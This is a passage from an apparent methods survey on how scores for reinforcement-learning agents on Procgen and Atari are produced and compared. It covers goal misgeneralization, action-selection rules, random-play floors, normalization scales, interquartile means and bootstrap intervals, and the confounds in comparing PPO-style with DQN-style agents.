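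Real training only approximates this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested it with PPO on simple grid versions of Maze and Keys and Chests, where the agent sees a map of objects instead of pixels. With ordinary random sampling, agents in the corner maze and Keys and Chests learned the right goal only when it conflicted with the wrong one on about 10 percent of levels. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 percent was enough, so CoinRun's 2 percent does not apply to every environment.

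In the corner maze, every regret-based method tested succeeded at a share of 1 percent, and some succeeded at lower shares. The best of them, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of high-regret levels. When given the true best return for each level, ACCEL succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

In practice, a designer seldom knows the best possible return and has to estimate it, for example from the highest score any attempt has reached. In Keys and Chests, errors in that estimate made ACCEL perform worse than random sampling. An adversary also can't replay a level that never appears, so when there were no conflicting levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create some. The method needs a reward that is correct on the rare levels it finds.

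Armstrong and colleagues' method, ACE, uses no rewards from the new levels. It uses 50 levels with moved coins to produce two guesses at what the reward was for, and a person picks the right one. After further training on that guess, the agent collected 71.70 percent of moved coins, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than fourfold improvement, but they are comparing the two agents' margins over the program that moves right at random. ACE is proprietary, and its developers tested it themselves on a single game.

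### Reading a high score on unseen levels

Comparing scores on unseen levels can mislead for the same reason. If one training method scores 9 out of 10 on unseen CoinRun levels and another scores 8, the higher-scoring agent may only be better at running to the right.

The seriousness of this problem depends on the game. Standard Maze puts the cheese in different places, so an agent that always went to one corner would score badly. Langosco and colleagues had to restrict the training levels to produce that failure, and they changed the balance of keys and chests for the same purpose. Of their three games, only CoinRun has the ambiguity in its standard form. Shah and colleagues warn that deliberately constructed examples, including many of their own, don't show how common goal misgeneralization is.

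To find out what an agent pursues, a tester has to guess which cue it might be following and separate that cue from the goal, as HackAtari did with the opponent's paddle in Pong. The tester also needs a baseline, such as a test with the coin made invisible, because an agent with the wrong goal can still collect more than half of the coins. Passing the test shows only that the agent doesn't rely on that cue, and it could still be relying on another feature that never varied in training.

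## How play is turned into a score

The same trained network can earn very different scores depending on how the tester runs it and summarizes the results. The tester chooses which saved version of the network to test, how it picks actions, which levels it plays and how long it may play. The tester then converts the returns to a common scale, averages them over games and estimates how much luck affected the result.

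### The version of the network

Training changes the network, so researchers save copies of it along the way, called *checkpoints*. The simplest practice is to test the last one. Some papers instead report the best checkpoint's score, which is inflated by luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints all play equally well, with a true average of 100, and each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The best of the 20 results will be about 119 on average. The inflation would be larger for an agent with more erratic results.

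Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that uneven scoring had distorted comparisons in Atari-100K, the low-data test. CURL appeared to beat DER, a version of Rainbow tuned for little data, but most of its lead disappeared when they scored DER as generously as CURL.

Another practice is to average the returns of recent training episodes, as Toromanoff and colleagues did with 100 consecutive episodes. This avoids picking a lucky checkpoint, but the network changes during those episodes, so the average combines returns from several slightly different policies.

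Selection can also be part of a training method. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) train DQN-style agents against gradually stronger pixel attacks. At each stage they may train several copies and continue from the best. This is legitimate, but a rival defence trained only once has fewer chances to succeed, so a fair comparison would give both the same number of attempts.

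### Sampling or taking the top action

A PPO agent plays almost the same way whether it samples its actions or always takes the most probable one, as long as the network gives one action nearly all the probability. If the probability is spread more evenly, the two methods can lead to very different play.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) measured the difference in eight Procgen games. The study trained six PPO agents per game on 200 easy levels for 8 million steps. Three used the standard IMPALA encoder, and three used a variant that combines features from all three encoder stages. Each agent then played 384 episodes on 100 unseen levels under each rule. The *random floor* is the average return of a player that chose uniformly at random among the 15 actions, tested on the same levels with the same procedure.

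| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Top action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the agents score 5.93 when they sample their actions, about five times the floor. The same agents score 0.60 when they always take their most probable action, and all six do worse than random play. A researcher who tested them only the second way would conclude that they had learned nothing useful.

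Sampling actions doesn't always score higher than taking the most probable one. All six FruitBot agents and five of the six BossFight agents did better with the most probable action, so no single correction can convert scores from one rule to the other.

Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes its top-ranked action may get stuck repeating a failing move, as Gamma's agent did in the 2020 Procgen competition.

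Duplicate actions are another possible cause. Three of the 15 actions in Miner move the player left. If a network gives each of them a probability of 0.15 and gives "up" 0.20, the total probability of moving left is 0.45, but the most probable single action is "up". Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. The agents still scored below the floor in Miner and Heist, and their CoinRun score fell further. Duplicates are therefore probably not the main cause, although the test did not group actions that are equivalent only in some situations.

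### What the random floor adds

Heist gives a reward of 10 for stealing a gem behind a series of locks and nothing otherwise, so a sampled return of 2.88 means the agents finished about 29 percent of the unseen levels. Random play finished about 32 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference in return runs from −0.86 to +0.31, so the experiment can't distinguish the agents from random play. The interval is also too wide to establish that the two are equal.

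Sampled play is only about as good as chance, and top-action play is far worse. Without the floor, a reader could easily mistake sampling for a great success, because its return is more than six times the top-action return of 0.45.

In Heist, agents that take the top action score below random play on both training and unseen levels, so the small gap between those two scores doesn't show how well they generalize. The gap is 0.71 with the top action, compared with 1.54 with sampling.

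Keshari also trained agents in three of the games for 25 million steps. In Heist, their sampled return on training levels rose to 6.94, well above the floor of 3.54, but on unseen levels it was 3.00, still indistinguishable from the floor of 3.15. The agents had learned to play their training levels with no measurable benefit on new ones. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps may not be the only reason for the change.

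After 8 million steps, sampled play scored clearly above the floor on unseen levels in five of the eight games. The results for BigFish and BossFight were inconclusive. All six agents in each of these two games beat the floor, but scores differed so much between the two encoders that the average was too uncertain to pass the study's test. In BigFish, for example, the standard encoder scored 1.22 and the variant 4.42.

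The floor is also a better check on learning than *entropy*, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probabilities. Entropy is zero if one action has all the probability and $\ln 15=2.71$ if all 15 actions are equally likely. High entropy is an unreliable sign that training failed. A threshold of 2.0 flagged six of the eight games, but in four of those six the sampled agents were clearly better than chance. This is partly because some actions are duplicates. FruitBot has only four actions with different effects, and about two-thirds of its agents' entropy came from spreading probability among equivalent actions.

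Random play is a low standard, however. A policy that always takes the same action, or one trained without seeing the screen, would often be harder to beat. In Dodgeball, the sampled score of 1.09 is clearly above the random-play floor of 0.47 but below the score of about 1.5 that a policy trained without seeing the screen achieves.

### An audit of twelve codebases

Keshari also read the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 to see which action rule other researchers use. The eleven that test agents on unseen levels all sample the actions of their PPO-style agents.

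Nine of the eleven sample actions during testing without setting this explicitly in the test code. Three inherit sampling from a default setting, and six test the agent with the same sampling code that collects its training experience. Those six also report a running average over test episodes played during training, instead of testing one fixed checkpoint. The agents didn't learn from these episodes, so the unseen levels stayed out of the training data.

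A reader often can't learn from the paper how actions were chosen, and someone who reruns the experiment with the top action may get a very different result. The audit doesn't show that any published score is wrong. All eleven projects use the same procedure for training and unseen levels, and sampling measures the policy that PPO trained. The audit covers only published code, and researchers may have used other scripts for their papers.

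The study is a preprint by one independent researcher. It covers one algorithm, half of Procgen's games and only the easy setting, with six agents per game in most comparisons. Keshari wrote the analysis plan after seeing initial results.

The agents were also weak, with CoinRun and BossFight scores clearly lower than published ones at the same stage of training. They trained for less than a third of the standard 25 million steps, without the usual rescaling of rewards. Better agents usually favour one action more strongly, so the action rule may matter less for them. But in Heist the problem persisted at 25 million steps, where choosing the top action scored 0.92 on unseen levels. The study is good evidence that the action rule can reverse a conclusion, but it doesn't show how often this has happened in published work.

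### Which levels, and for how long

A Procgen test samples levels from a much larger set, and the sample changes each time unless the tester fixes the random seed. Keshari compared the two encoders in Heist after 25 million steps, using three samples of levels. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the encoders were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. A researcher who tested on only one sample might have reported a significant difference on unseen levels or no significant difference, depending on the sample.

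The number of episodes limits how precisely an average return can be measured. Random play in CoinRun completes about 33 percent of levels and earns 10 for each, so one episode's return has a standard deviation of about 4.7. The standard error of the average is $4.7/\sqrt{384}=0.24$ over 384 episodes. Over ten episodes it would be 1.5, too large to tell the random-play floor of 3.28 from a return of 5. More episodes give a better estimate of how one trained agent plays, but not of how much a second training run would differ.

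Atari scores also depend on the time limit. Toromanoff and colleagues note that an agent that never dies in Atlantis or Enduro scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. Across all their games, Rainbow's median score rose from 2.35 percent with a five-minute limit to 2.83 percent with no limit, on the scale where the human world record is 100 percent.

Software faults can also distort a score. When an agent reaches one million points in Asterix, the emulator returns a reward of minus one million and the total resets to zero. An agent that earns 1,050,000 points can therefore have a recorded score of 50,000 and rank below a much weaker player.

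### Two scales with different zeros

Raw scores from different games can't sensibly be averaged. A perfect Pong score is 21, while a good RoadRunner score is in the tens of thousands. Researchers therefore convert each game's score to a common scale first.

Atari papers usually report the *human-normalised score*:

$$\text{score}_{\text{Atari}}=\frac{R_{\text{agent}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{human}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

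Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and the human reference player gets 1, or 100 percent. There is no upper limit. If random play earns 200 points and the human earns 1,200, an agent that earns 3,200 points gets a score of 3.0.

The usual human reference is far below the best human play. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the median world record was about 4,400 percent on this scale. Rainbow's published median of about 200 percent was above the usual reference, but its median was only 4.2 percent when they used the world records as the reference instead.

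Procgen uses a *min-max score*:

$$\text{score}_{\text{Procgen}}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

Cobbe and colleagues set $R_{\min}$ to the score of a policy trained with the picture masked, which is what an agent can get without seeing the game. How they set $R_{\max}$ depended on the game. For 11 games, they could easily work out the maximum. For CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, they averaged the highest achievable reward over many generated levels. For StarPilot and FruitBot, they used the score that PPO reached after 8 billion steps, which they judged to be close to optimal.

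CoinRun's constants at the easy setting are 5 and 10, so the sampled return of 5.72 becomes

$$\frac{5.72-5}{10-5}=0.14$$

and random play's return of 3.28 becomes

$$\frac{3.28-5}{10-5}=-0.34$$

Random play scores below zero because zero is the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen, and such a policy can still learn something useful. In CoinRun, it can complete about half the levels by moving right and jumping, whereas a random player also wastes time moving left.

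The easy and hard settings have different normalization constants in most games. A FruitBot return of 5 becomes a score of 0 with the hard constants (5 and 27.2) but 0.19 with the easy constants (−1.5 and 32.4), so using the wrong pair can make an agent look better or worse than it is.

The same score means different things on Atari and Procgen. An Atari agent that scores 0.5 is halfway from random play to a particular human reference, which may be easy or hard to beat. A Procgen agent that scores 0.5 is halfway from what a policy can earn without seeing the screen to roughly the best possible return. In CoinRun, a score of 0.5 means completing 75 percent of the levels. An Atari agent with a score of 2.0 is therefore not necessarily better than a Procgen agent with 0.8, and a fall of 0.3 on one scale can't be compared with a fall of 0.3 on the other.

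Some Procgen papers use a third scale, dividing each score by PPO's score in the same game. This gives a lot of weight to games where PPO does badly. Suppose PPO scores 1 in BossFight and 30 in StarPilot, and a new method scores 3 and 33. The ratios are 3.0 and 1.1, so the new method appears about twice as good on average. On the easy min-max scale, the average rises only from 0.24 to 0.35. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two scales on published Procgen results. Readers need to know which scale a paper uses to judge the size of an improvement.

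### An attacked agent and the floor

Oikarinen and colleagues found that an attack that changed each pixel by up to 5/255 lowered PPO's return on unseen CoinRun levels from 6.65 to 3.36 when the agent took its most probable action. The agent seems to keep about half of its performance, but interpreting that drop requires comparing both returns with a random policy's score.

Random play scores 3.28 on Keshari's unseen CoinRun levels. PPO scores 3.37 points more than that without the attack and 0.08 points more with it. By this measure, the attack removed about 98 percent of the agent's advantage over random play. The remaining 0.08 is only a third of the standard error of the random-play score, so the true advantage could easily be zero.

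The comparison is approximate because the two numbers come from different procedures. Keshari used 384 episodes on 100 levels, while Oikarinen and colleagues used 1,000 episodes on levels from the full range. A direct comparison would require testing a random player with the second procedure.

The same attack did less damage in FruitBot. PPO scored 8.51 on unseen levels under attack, far above Keshari's floor of −2.66, so it kept some useful skill. Jumper has no matching floor, but its $R_{\min}$ at the easy setting, which is the score an agent can earn without seeing the screen, is 3. The attacked agent scored barely more than that on unseen levels, at 3.15, and the defended agent, RADIAL-PPO, scored only slightly higher, at 3.59.

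A stricter reference also casts doubt on one of RADIAL-PPO's successes. Its CoinRun return stayed at about 6.7 on unseen levels under every attack, but Wu and Vorobeychik report that repeating one well-chosen action scores about as much as RADIAL-PPO does at any attack budget. Changes to the picture can't affect a player that ignores it, so the steady score could mean either that RADIAL-PPO still reads the screen correctly under attack or that it ignores the screen. Retesting the agent with the picture masked would help to separate the two explanations.

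### Averaging over games

Once each game has a normalised score, the simplest summary is the mean. Cobbe and colleagues recommend it for Procgen because they made the games similarly difficult and because the scores almost always lie between 0 and 1. In Atari, an agent may score 50 times the human reference in one game, which can outweigh poor play in dozens of others.

Atari papers have often used the median over games because extreme scores don't affect it. But the median depends directly on only one or two games. Atari-100K has 26 games, so the median is halfway between the 13th and 14th scores. An agent could drop to zero in its 12 worst games without changing it.

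With only a few training runs per game, chance strongly affects which games fall in the middle and what they score. Agarwal and colleagues trained several Atari-100K methods 100 times on each game, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs and recalculated the median. The results varied so much that a lucky set of runs could be mistaken for an improvement in the algorithm. Medians from a few runs can also be systematically too high or too low, because the median of noisy averages doesn't necessarily equal the median of the true averages.

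They recommend the *interquartile mean* (IQM). To calculate it, a researcher puts the scores from every run of every game into one list, sorts them, removes the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Here is an invented example with four games and two runs each:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
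| D | 0.8 | 7.5 | 4.15 |

The sorted list is 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 7.5. Removing the two lowest and two highest scores leaves 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, so the IQM is 0.50. The mean is 1.35, mostly because of one run in game D, and the median of the four game averages is 0.55.

If the second run of game C had scored 0.6 instead of 1.2, the median would have fallen from 0.55 to 0.40, but the IQM only from 0.50 to 0.45. The IQM is less sensitive to one unlucky run because it averages the middle half of all the scores.

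The IQM can hide failures, however. If the two lowest scores fell to −5, the IQM would still be 0.50. This is a serious limitation in a robustness study, where a collapse in a few games may be the most important result, so such a study should also report each game's score.

### How the uncertainty is estimated

Researchers rarely train enough agents to measure directly how much a summary score varies. The *stratified bootstrap* estimates this variation from the runs they have. For each game, it draws the original number of runs at random from that game's results, with replacement, so one run may appear twice and another not at all. It then calculates the IQM of the new set and repeats the process thousands of times. "Stratified" means that the runs are drawn game by game, which keeps each game's share of the total the same.

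*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses this method on 56 Atari games with three runs each, which gives 168 scores. It creates 50,000 new sets of 168 scores and calculates a summary for each. The 95 percent interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these summaries.

Many repetitions make the calculation precise, but they can't make up for having only three runs. In any game, all three draws have a one-in-nine chance of picking the same run. If the three original runs happened to be similar, the method will also underestimate how much that game's results vary. Combining 56 games reduces the problem for the overall score, but a bootstrap interval for one game with three runs would be of little use.

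These intervals reflect differences between training runs. They don't account for the choice of action rule, checkpoint or time limit, so two papers can report narrow intervals that don't overlap only because they tested their agents differently.

### Rankings that changed

Agarwal and colleagues used these methods to re-examine published comparisons. In Atari-100K, the published medians put CURL and OTR ahead of DER. OTR and DER are both versions of Rainbow tuned for small amounts of data. Neither lead held up when the researchers ran each algorithm many times and tested them all with the same procedure.

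On the full Atari suite, the comparisons between DQN and C51 and between Rainbow and M-IQN also changed. M-IQN adds M-DQN's reward bonus to IQN. In Procgen, the comparison between UCB-DrAC and PLR changed. UCB-DrAC trains PPO on altered copies of the image and learns which alterations help, while PLR chooses which training levels the agent replays.

These changes don't mean that the original researchers reported their scores incorrectly. A single number per method gives a ranking even when the difference between methods is smaller than the variation between runs, while an interval may show that there is no clear winner.

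The comparison between Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN, the agent Toromanoff and colleagues introduced, has a similar weakness. With no time limit, Rainbow-IQN's median score was 3.13 percent of the world record and Rainbow's was 2.83 percent, but most games had only one training run. In 14 games with five runs each, the standard deviation of the median was about 0.2 percentage points. The median over the full set may vary less because it covers more games, but a lead of 0.3 percentage points isn't large compared with that deviation. Rainbow-IQN also scored higher throughout training, which is some further evidence in its favour, although scores from the same training curve aren't independent of each other.

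### Choosing the games

The choice of games can change a conclusion even if every score is accurate. On the min-max scale, Keshari's agents average 0.19 on unseen levels across eight games after 8 million steps, and 0.33 across three games after 25 million. In those three games, the agents already averaged 0.29 after 8 million steps, so the improvement is 0.04 rather than 0.14.

| Game | 8 million steps | 25 million steps |
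|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| FruitBot | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Heist | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The small average improvement from longer training comes almost entirely from StarPilot, where the gain was large. In FruitBot, the agents that trained longer did worse on unseen levels, so the measured effect of longer training depends on which game is studied.

Researchers sometimes choose games after seeing some results. Toromanoff and colleagues picked their 14 games partly because Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN had scored very differently on them in the first run. Repeating those games is a sensible way to check whether the differences were real. But some of the differences were probably large by chance, so an average that includes the first run may exaggerate the differences between the agents.

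The choice of games can change which defence looks better. Li and colleagues found that CAR-DQN beat RADIAL-DQN under 5/255 pixel attacks in Pong and BankHeist but lost to it in Freeway and RoadRunner.

A smaller set of games can still be useful if researchers choose it systematically. *Atari-5* (2022) proposes five games to stand in for the full Atari suite, and fits formulas that estimate an agent's scores in other games from its scores in a small set. This could save a lot of computation. But formulas fitted to ordinary scores may not work for attacked agents or altered games. This is because two games can be similarly hard to learn and still differ in how easily a small change disrupts play.

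The usual bootstrap interval treats the games as fixed, so it doesn't indicate how an algorithm would do on other games. Agarwal and colleagues also tried resampling the games along with the runs, which gives wider intervals. A study of pixel attacks in Atari that used only the usual four games would generally get a very wide interval from this method, however many training runs it included.

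## Comparing PPO-style and DQN-style agents

Because researchers mostly test DQN-style agents on Atari and PPO-style agents on Procgen, a difference between their published results may come from the algorithm, the games or both.

Even papers that use both suites, such as those by Oikarinen and colleagues and by Klein and colleagues, often do not directly compare PPO-style agents with DQN-style agents. This suits their purpose of comparing an agent with an improved version of itself, but it leaves open which family is more robust.

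Let $k(a,b)$ be the share of its score that algorithm $a$ keeps on benchmark $b$ when a tester changes something. The difference between a PPO result from Procgen and a DQN result from Atari has two parts:

$$k(\text{PPO},\text{Procgen})-k(\text{DQN},\text{Atari})=\underbrace{k(\text{PPO},\text{Procgen})-k(\text{DQN},\text{Procgen})}_{\text{algorithm}}+\underbrace{k(\text{DQN},\text{Procgen})-k(\text{DQN},\text{Atari})}_{\text{benchmark}}$$

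Suppose PPO keeps 80 percent of its score in Procgen and DQN keeps 50 percent in Atari. Telling whether the difference comes from the algorithm or the games requires running DQN on Procgen. If DQN keeps 50 percent there too, the algorithm explains the whole difference; if it keeps 80 percent, the games do.

### Rainbow and PPO on Procgen

Cobbe and colleagues compared Rainbow, a DQN-style agent, with PPO on all 16 Procgen games. Both agents used the IMPALA encoder and trained for 200 million steps on the hard setting, with three runs per game.

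With its default settings, Rainbow struggled to learn anything beyond trivial behaviour on Procgen, even though the agents collected experience from 64 copies of the game at once and stored it in one memory. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that Procgen's variety made the gradients too noisy. A small batch drawn from many different levels may update the network in a way that suits those few examples and little else.

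They therefore ran eight workers in parallel, each with its own batch, and averaged the workers' gradients before every update. If the examples are independent, averaging over eight times as many reduces the random error in the gradient by a factor of $\sqrt 8$, or about 2.8. Rainbow's performance improved greatly. To save time, they then made each batch 16 times larger, updated the network 16 times less often and raised the learning rate fourfold, without hurting performance. Each update in the final version used 4,096 transitions, compared with 32 by default.

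After these changes, PPO was still much more consistent across the 16 games, but Rainbow did significantly better in several of them. Cobbe and colleagues couldn't explain the instability behind Rainbow's low scores in other games.

Both agents were trained and tested on the full range of levels, so the comparison measures how well they learn from an unlimited supply of levels. It doesn't show which would do better on new levels after training on 500. The ranking might change, since one entrant in the 2020 Procgen competition came second with unlimited levels but eighth with 200.

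The two agents also differed in more than their learning rule. The transition counts in this table follow from the published settings.

| Setting | PPO | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Games played in parallel | 256 | 512 |
| Transitions per update | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Average number of times each transition is used | 3 | 8 |
| Rewards | Rescaled | Unchanged |

The discount factors may matter a lot in games where the reward comes at the end. When an agent in CoinRun is 300 steps from the coin, PPO's discount factor reduces the reward to 74 percent of its full value, while Rainbow's reduces it to 5 percent. The network's errors can more easily obscure the smaller value. Some of PPO's consistency could therefore come from its discount factor, which Rainbow could also have used.

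### PPO on Atari

The opposite test, moving PPO from Procgen to Atari, was more successful. Cobbe and colleagues ran the PPO version they had tuned for Procgen on Atari games, with four stacked frames and no sticky actions, and reported competitive performance.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger set of results. The paper introduces DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains inside it. For comparison, the team ran PPO with fixed settings across eight benchmarks, including 57 Atari games and all of Procgen. With sticky actions and 200 million frames of training, PPO beat the usual human reference score in roughly two-thirds of the Atari games.

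It is tempting to compare these scores with those of the DQN agents that Machado and colleagues trained with sticky actions:

| Game | DQN, 50 million frames | PPO, 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 3,123 | 47,190 |
| Beam Rider | 4,552 | 7,973 |
| Freeway | 31.6 | 33 |
| Seaquest | 1,431 | 1,927 |
| Space Invaders | 687 | 3,489 |

PPO scores higher in all five games, but it trained four times as long and used the larger IMPALA encoder. It also used a frame skip of four, while DQN used five. The table therefore shows that PPO can learn these games, but not whether it would learn them better than DQN under equal conditions.

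The two moves suggest that PPO's settings carry over between the suites more easily than Rainbow's, but the moves are not equally demanding. PPO's settings went from Procgen, which has endless new levels, to Atari, where the games barely vary, while Rainbow's went from Atari to Procgen. A fairer check would tune Rainbow on Procgen and then run it on Atari.

### A Q-learning agent on unseen levels

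*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) compares how well PPO-style and DQN-style agents generalize. It tests a new DQN-style agent on unseen levels under Procgen's standard easy protocol.

The agent has 16 networks, each of which predicts a distribution of returns for every action, as QR-DQN does. The agent takes the action with the highest average predicted return across all the networks. The paper reports a mean min-max score of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for PPO. The PPO figures are taken from Cobbe and colleagues' published results, not from new runs.

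The returns for individual games vary much more than the averages:

| Game | PPO: return | Q-learning: return | PPO: min-max score | Q-learning: min-max score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 16.0 | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| StarPilot | 25.0 | 54.9 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| BigFish | 3.0 | 18.1 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| FruitBot | 27.0 | 25.7 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Miner | 9.0 | 6.1 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Chaser | 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
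| CoinRun | 8.8 | 6.0 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Heist | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.20 | −0.38 |
| Maze | 5.7 | 2.0 | 0.14 | −0.60 |

These returns don't support the reported lead. Normalized with Procgen's constants for the easy setting, they average 0.34 for the Q-learning agent and 0.33 for PPO across the 16 games. The Q-learning agent reaches 0.40 only if its negative scores in Heist and Maze are counted as zero, and doing the same for PPO would raise its average to 0.34. The two published averages seem to have been calculated differently.

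The Q-learning agent scores higher in nine games, but in three of those its return is higher by 0.2 or less. Most of its advantage comes from Dodgeball, StarPilot and BigFish. Across the other 13 games, PPO averages 0.37 and the Q-learning agent 0.26. The paper also reports interquartile means of 0.39 for the Q-learning agent and 0.27 for PPO, but that measure leaves out the Q-learning agent's failures in Heist and Maze.

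The paper attributes the weak results in Chaser, Heist and Maze to rare rewards that come long after the actions that earned them. This explanation is plausible for Heist and Maze, where the only reward comes at the end. It fits Chaser less well, since the player gets a small reward for every orb collected.

The rule for choosing actions could also explain the failures in mazes. In the tests, the Q-learning agent always took its highest-valued action, whereas researchers normally let PPO agents sample actions on Procgen. Maze gives a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, so a return of 2.0 means the agent solved about 20 percent of the mazes. A policy trained without seeing the screen solves about half. The agent may have got stuck repeating a failed move. Keshari suggests the same explanation for PPO's failures in Heist when it always took its top action. Getting stuck is probably less likely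 in StarPilot and Dodgeball, where enemies keep moving and the screen changes even if the player does nothing useful.

Testing the same Q-learning agent with occasional random moves would show how much of its performance loss comes from getting stuck. If its score in Maze rose from 2.0 to 5.0, the problem would lie largely in the test procedure. If it stayed at 2.0, the agent probably never learned to find its way.

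### Recoloured bricks in Breakout

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of robustness in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN on four Atari games, with ten agents for each game-algorithm pair. All the agents had the same small Nature-CNN-type encoder.

The study measured which objects influenced each network. Its main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the network's output, dividing the credit at each layer among the units that contributed to it, until every input pixel has a share. Beylier and colleagues added up the shares for each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averaged them over 50 labelled inputs. They used the same inputs throughout training, so any change in the shares came from changes in the network.

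Early in training on Breakout, the influence of the bricks and the score display fell in all four algorithms, while that of the ball and paddle rose, even before the agents' scores improved much. By the end of training, the bricks accounted for about 60 percent of the total influence in DQN and QR-DQN, compared with about 20 percent in A2C and PPO.

This suggests that DQN and QR-DQN should suffer more if the bricks look different. Beylier and colleagues tested the prediction by changing the bricks' colour and measuring the relative change in score:

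$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{changed}}-r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means the agent scores nothing in the altered game. All ten agents of each type were tested every million training steps, with ten episodes in each version of the game.

| Algorithm | Usual score, about | Influence of bricks, about | Effect of recolouring the bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
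| A2C | 400 | 20% | $\Delta r$ near 0 |
| PPO | 400 | 20% | $\Delta r$ near 0 |
| QR-DQN | 400 | 60% | $\Delta r$ approaches −1 |
| DQN | 200 | 60% | $\Delta r$ approaches −1 |

As a control, the team recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels but had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms. The failures were therefore specific to the bricks rather than a reaction to colour changes in general.

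DQN's lower score in the normal game can't explain its fragility, because QR-DQN matched PPO's score there and still failed. The encoder can't explain it either, since all four algorithms used the same one. But other settings differed. PPO and A2C played 100 games in parallel, PPO used a discount factor of 0.98 and the others 0.99, and each algorithm had its own learning rate. Beylier and colleagues deliberately treat an algorithm and its usual settings as one package, so their result ranks the packages and doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule.

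The test covers one change to one game, and an older result makes it harder to interpret. In Farebrother's experiments, DQN agents kept about 60 percent of their Breakout score when the bricks were invisible until the ball hit them, which seems a larger change than recolouring them. Those agents had trained with sticky actions and averaged only 72.5 points in the normal game, so they may have relied on the bricks less than Beylier's did.

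PPO isn't robust to all colour changes. It lost more than a fifth of its score in HackAtari's version of Freeway where all the cars are the same colour. The Breakout result is good evidence that two algorithms with the same encoder can learn to depend on different objects. How much that matters depends on which object the tester changes.

### Six differences that come with the algorithms

Each comparison above leaves some settings unequal. Six of these mismatches are common enough to check for in any paper that claims one family is more robust.

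Researchers often change the encoder with the benchmark, and one who used Atari's usual Nature-CNN on Procgen could wrongly blame PPO for the poor results. In the 2026 comparison, the Q-learning agent used 16 networks with a custom encoder, while PPO used one IMPALA network. Trumpp and colleagues gained 28 percent by changing the IMPALA encoder, which is more than Q-learning's reported 21 percent lead over PPO.

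Frames and steps are easy to confuse. Hafner and colleagues list 200 million "environment steps" for Atari and 50 million for Procgen, but the agents made 50 million decisions on each benchmark because of Atari's frame skip.

Rainbow worked on Procgen only after Cobbe and colleagues put considerable effort into tuning it. A team that tried only the default settings could have reported their failure as a finding about DQN-style agents. Procgen also favored PPO, because the researchers who calibrated the benchmark's difficulty used PPO as their standard agent. Atari similarly favors DQN, which Mnih and colleagues developed on Atari games.

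The number of *parallel environments* determines how varied the newest experience is. An agent that plays 256 Procgen games at once sees up to 256 levels at a time, while an agent that plays a single game sees one level for hundreds of steps. This difference may matter less than it seems to, because Hafner and colleagues found in earlier experiments that the performance of both PPO and Dreamer was robust to the number of environments. They used 16 for most benchmarks.

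Reward clipping can lead DQN and PPO agents to favor different targets. A DQN agent with clipped rewards receives the same reward for a 10-point target as for a 200-point one, whereas PPO versions usually divide rewards by a common scale, which keeps the ratio of 1 to 20. If a tester removes the 10-point targets, the PPO agent may lose less of its score simply because it had been collecting the 200-point ones.

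The rule for choosing actions usually differs too. On unseen CoinRun levels, the Q-learning agent scored 6.0 when always taking its top-ranked action, far below PPO's published 8.8. The gap is much smaller against Oikarinen's PPO agents, which scored 6.65 under the same rule.

### How much PPO differs from itself

The CoinRun results also differ between two versions of PPO. Cobbe's and Oikarinen's agents both followed the easy protocol with the IMPALA encoder. On unseen levels, Cobbe's version has a published return of 8.8 and Oikarinen's has 7.99 with sampling, or 0.76 and 0.60 on the min-max scale. The two teams may have sampled different levels or calculated their averages differently, but a gap of 0.16 within one algorithm is large compared with many claimed improvements.

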